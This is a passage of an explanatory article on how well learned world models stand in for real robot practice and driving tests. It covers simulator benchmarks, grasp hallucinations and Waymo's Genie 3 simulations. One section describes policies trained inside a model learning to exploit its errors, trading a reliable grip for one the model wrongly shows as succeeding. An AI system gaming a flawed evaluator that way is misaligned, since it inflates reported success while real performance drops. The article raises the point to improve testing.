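The factor by which an error is multiplied at each prediction step is below 1 when physical constraints reduce the error. A ball that rolls into the corner of a tray ends up there whether or not its predicted speed was right, and a drawer can only move along its rails. The factor is above 1 when a small error changes the outcome, as when a gripper is a few millimetres off and misses the cup. It can also rise because a slightly wrong predicted image looks unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse.

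Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a little noise to the earlier frames during training, so that the model learns to continue from imperfect inputs. Their simulator ran for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, and the picture stayed stable. If its errors had grown as fast as the rolling ball's, it would have become useless within seconds. But a stable picture can still be wrong, and they compared the simulator's output with real recordings for only the first 19 seconds.

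### Policies that practised only in the model

For each real task, Wang and colleagues trained the simulator on about 600 episodes of a two-armed robot playing with the objects, which took one person around six hours to record. They then demonstrated the task in the simulator using a keyboard or hand-held controller, with no robot or objects present. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations from the simulator, the real robot or a mixture of both.

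| Policy | Average score, simulator demonstrations only | Average score, real demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe policies trained only on simulator output as comparable to those trained on real data. This is fair for Diffusion Policy and ACT, which are much smaller than π0.5, because one did slightly better with simulator output and the other with real data. But π0.5's score generally rose with the share of real demonstrations and ended almost 16 points higher, so "comparable" is a generous description of its results.

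The experiment was too small to settle the matter. The scores cover five tasks, one of which ran in the physics engine MuJoCo instead of the real world. On the four real tasks, each policy had only ten attempts per mixture. If each attempt was scored only as a pass or a fail, chance would typically shift the difference between two of these averages by about 7 points. The gap for π0.5 is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain, and the other two policies could each have lost several points without the experiment detecting it. The π0.5 result also fits Levine's prediction that stronger models learn less from substitutes, but it comes from only one model in one experiment.

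A policy trained only on a learned simulator's output still depends on real data. The 600 play episodes used to train the simulator come to about 200 minutes of robot recordings per task. On three of the real tasks, an expert demonstration lasted roughly ten seconds, so the 100 demonstrations that the simulator replaced would have taken about 17 minutes to record. Play is easier to record than skilled demonstrations, and one simulator can generate any number of demonstrations, but it saves recording time only when a developer needs many more than 100.

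The simulator was more convincing for comparing policies. Wang and colleagues ran policies from several stages of training in the simulator and on the real robot, using the same 20 starting positions. On all four tasks, policies that did better in the simulator generally did better on the robot. The simulator's scores were slightly too high on three of the tasks. A developer could use it to choose which versions to test on a real robot, much as World Labs does with its simulations.

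These tests all stayed close to the training data. Each simulator covered a single task, the starting positions came from the range it had trained on, and the researchers restricted some movements, for example by keeping the arms in a flat plane while they pushed a block. The project page for a related system, *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues), shows policies trained purely in a learned model folding cloth and inserting a plug on a real robot, but gives no success rates. According to the page, the cloth in its demo will look strange if users move the arms to positions outside the training data.

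### Accurate arms and misplaced objects

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test. It uses 335 recordings of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. A world model received the first image and the full list of recorded movements, and had to generate the video, which the researchers compared with the real recording. In the recordings where a person was in control, which last about two minutes each, around 40% of the attempts fail, so a model can't do well by always showing success.

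One score measures whether the arm or object is in the right place in the generated video. Software matches points on the real arm or object to points in the generated frame. A clear match gets full marks if it is within 30 pixels of the correct position and no marks beyond 150. Over the first 30 seconds on AgiBot's G2 robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models scored higher on the arm or hand than on the object, whichever body was doing the task.

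The arm's motion is easier to predict than the object's, because the commands specify where the arm should go. The object's path depends on whether the fingers touched it, how firmly, and whether it slipped. In one recording, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the generated video shows the fruit rising with the gripper. In another, the real robot ends with every drawer closed, while the generated arm follows almost the right path but leaves a drawer open.

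Long recordings made matters worse. The overall score averages position, outcome and the appearance of the arm and objects.

| Model | First 30 seconds | Full recording, about two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

IRASim ranked last of these four in the first 30 seconds and second at the end, so performance in the first 30 seconds is a poor guide to performance in the next 90. GE-Sim 2.0 held up best, though it is about an eighth of the size of the Cosmos 3 version in the test. It receives the gripper's commanded path drawn onto the camera image and uses four earlier frames, whereas Cosmos 3 uses one. Either difference could explain its lead, as could its pretraining on a very similar AgiBot robot. Its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 20 points to 7 on a different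 make of robot.

Even GE-Sim 2.0 predicted the arm's position far more accurately than the outcome. Across three camera views, its score for the arm's position fell only from 97.5 in the first 30 seconds to 97.0 over the full recording, while its score for correct outcomes fell from 72.5 to 60.3.

A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, judged the outcomes by checking statements, for example that the yellow towel is in the gripper. Machine judges were unreliable in the accident study, so this method deserves some suspicion, but Duan and colleagues did check it. When they swapped in an earlier frame that showed a different outcome, the outcome score fell by 68% on average. In side-by-side comparisons, people agreed with the benchmark's measures in 88% to 93% of cases.

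### Why a miss turns into a catch

The most likely cause of hallucinated grasps is that most recorded demonstrations succeed. People record robots to teach them a task, so they leave out most failed attempts. In *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, O'Shei (2026) attributes the errors to training data in which an object near a closing gripper nearly always moves with it.

This effect can be strong. Suppose the camera image just before a grasp is ambiguous, and that this kind of image comes before 30% of misses but only 10% of catches, so it is a warning of a miss. If 950 of 1,000 training grasps succeed, the image appears before 95 catches and 15 misses. A model that has learned the data perfectly will therefore give a miss a probability of only 14% after such an image. If it generates the most likely future, it will show a catch every time.

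If 20% of the training grasps fail, the probability of a miss given the same image is 43%, so a catch is still the better prediction. If 40% fail, the probability rises to 67% and a miss becomes the better prediction. Duan and colleagues made training recordings for the G2 with about 20% failed or clumsy attempts, and test recordings with about 40%. They included the failures so that models would not associate every movement with success.

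They didn't train the same model with different shares of failures, so the explanation remains untested. The models drew wrong outcomes even after training on some failures, perhaps because 20% was too small a share, or because the models didn't notice visible evidence of a miss, much as the video generators in FlipTest didn't use the position of a box. More recordings of failures would fix only a shortage of failures. Such recordings are easy to collect, because an unskilled operator or a half-trained policy fails often. Wang and colleagues used recordings of play, which didn't have to end in success, and this may be one reason their simulator worked as well as it did.

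### High rewards from poor predictions

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, October 2026) showed that a robot's good performance with the help of a world model doesn't prove that the model is accurate. The paper studied three models that predict summaries instead of pixels: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which follows LeCun's design. It used very simple simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm.

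Each model received a starting point and a list of actions, then predicted ahead without seeing anything new. The score measures how closely its predicted summary matched the summary it computed from the true observations, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. On the cart task, a TD-MPC2 model given the exact positions and speeds scored 83% after 30 steps and earned a reward of 878. A version given one camera image and the true starting speeds scored 5%, so its predictions were nearly worthless by then, but it still earned 865.

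When trained on images, all three kinds of model made forecasts that drifted away from the true motion within 30 steps of the cart task, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Part of the reason is that a single image doesn't show speed. Estimates of speed from the models' summaries were much worse than estimates of position, and supplying the true speeds improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not those of DreamerV3.

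The rewards stayed high because these agents don't rely on long predictions. As Reka's *WorldModelGym* explains, an agent with a world model updates its estimate of the world from what it observes after each action, which corrects much of the accumulated error. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also have parts that learn directly which actions earn reward, and these can make up for bad predictions. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts from TD-MPC2 and planned with its predictions alone, rewards for the image-based versions dropped sharply on the pendulum and the cart.

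A policy that practises inside a learned simulator gets no such corrections, because every observation comes from the model. The 0.6-second result is therefore a reason for caution about using these models as simulators, but it is not a limit on all of them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their three tasks as counterexamples to the idea that success implies an accurate model. Wang and colleagues' simulator, which was trained on far more varied movement relative to the size of its task, stayed close to real recordings for much longer.

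### Waymo's generated streets

The best-known commercial use is in driving. In February 2026, Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the traffic or send the car along a different route. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

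Waymo uses simulations based on Genie 3 to test how its driving software handles events its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. It also replays recorded drives with changes, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the model to help it expand into more markets.

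The announcement's evidence is a set of example videos. They show that the model can produce varied and convincing scenes, but Waymo gives no figure for how often a simulated drive ends the same way as the real one. Waymo says that long simulations are harder to keep stable, but that a more efficient version of the model handles them.

Driving is in some ways easier to simulate than handling fruit. The car mostly has to avoid touching things, so a simulation can be useful without modelling contact well. To test whether the software brakes for an elephant, the simulator mainly has to make the elephant look right to the sensors and move plausibly. Replaying a recorded drive with a changed decision is harder, because the result depends on how other people would have reacted. If the recorded car gave way, the recording shows what the other driver did next, but not whether that driver would have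 braked if the car had kept going. A model trained mostly on drivers who avoid collisions might make the other driver brake every time, an error similar to the missed fruit.

### Checking the model where a policy will exploit it

Few existing tests directly address whether a learned simulator can stand in for the real world. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, found only 11 that explicitly compare policies built on world models with policies that act directly, and only four that carry a prediction through to an executed action. It concludes that "we cannot yet tell" whether world models make better robots.

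The most serious omission in the evidence concerns policies trained inside the model, which can learn to exploit its errors. Suppose a careful grip works 90% of the time both in the model and in reality. A hasty grip works 50% of the time in reality but 95% in the model, because the model shows some near misses as successful grips. A robot trained in the model will learn the hasty grip, and its real success rate will fall from 90% to 50% while its simulated success rate rises. Comparing a set of careful policies in both settings, as Wang and colleagues did, would not reveal this. Among roughly forty recent works that use world models for decisions, Yu and colleagues found about a dozen that test whether a model ranks fixed policies correctly, and essentially none that measure how far simulated and real success diverge after training in the model.

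An experiment could test whether a learned simulator can stand in for the real world by giving three teams the same number of hours with a real robot. One team would record demonstrations, another would measure the scene for a physics engine, and the third would train a learned simulator. Each would train the same policy, and the teams with simulators could train in them for as long as they liked. Testers would then run each policy on the real robot about 250 times, enough to detect a difference between 75% and 85% success. They should include tasks with towels and liquids, where learned simulators have the most to offer, and repeat the comparison with 1, 10 and 100 hours of robot time.

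The team using the learned simulator would also compare the simulator's predicted success rate with the real one at regular points during practice. To find the source of any errors, the team would train copies of the simulator on sets of recordings in which 5%, 20% and 40% of attempts fail, and have the robot try several movements from the same starting position, including deliberate misses.

If the policies from the learned simulator matched the others and the predicted rate stayed close to the real one, the simulator could replace further real-world practice on those tasks. If the two rates diverged as practice went on, developers would have to keep making new recordings on the robot, especially of whatever the policy had learned to exploit. Waymo could run a similar check without any new driving. It could start simulations from the opening seconds of recorded drives that the model had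 not trained on, give the simulated car the same steering and braking as the real one, and publish how often the other road users ended up in the same places as in the recordings.
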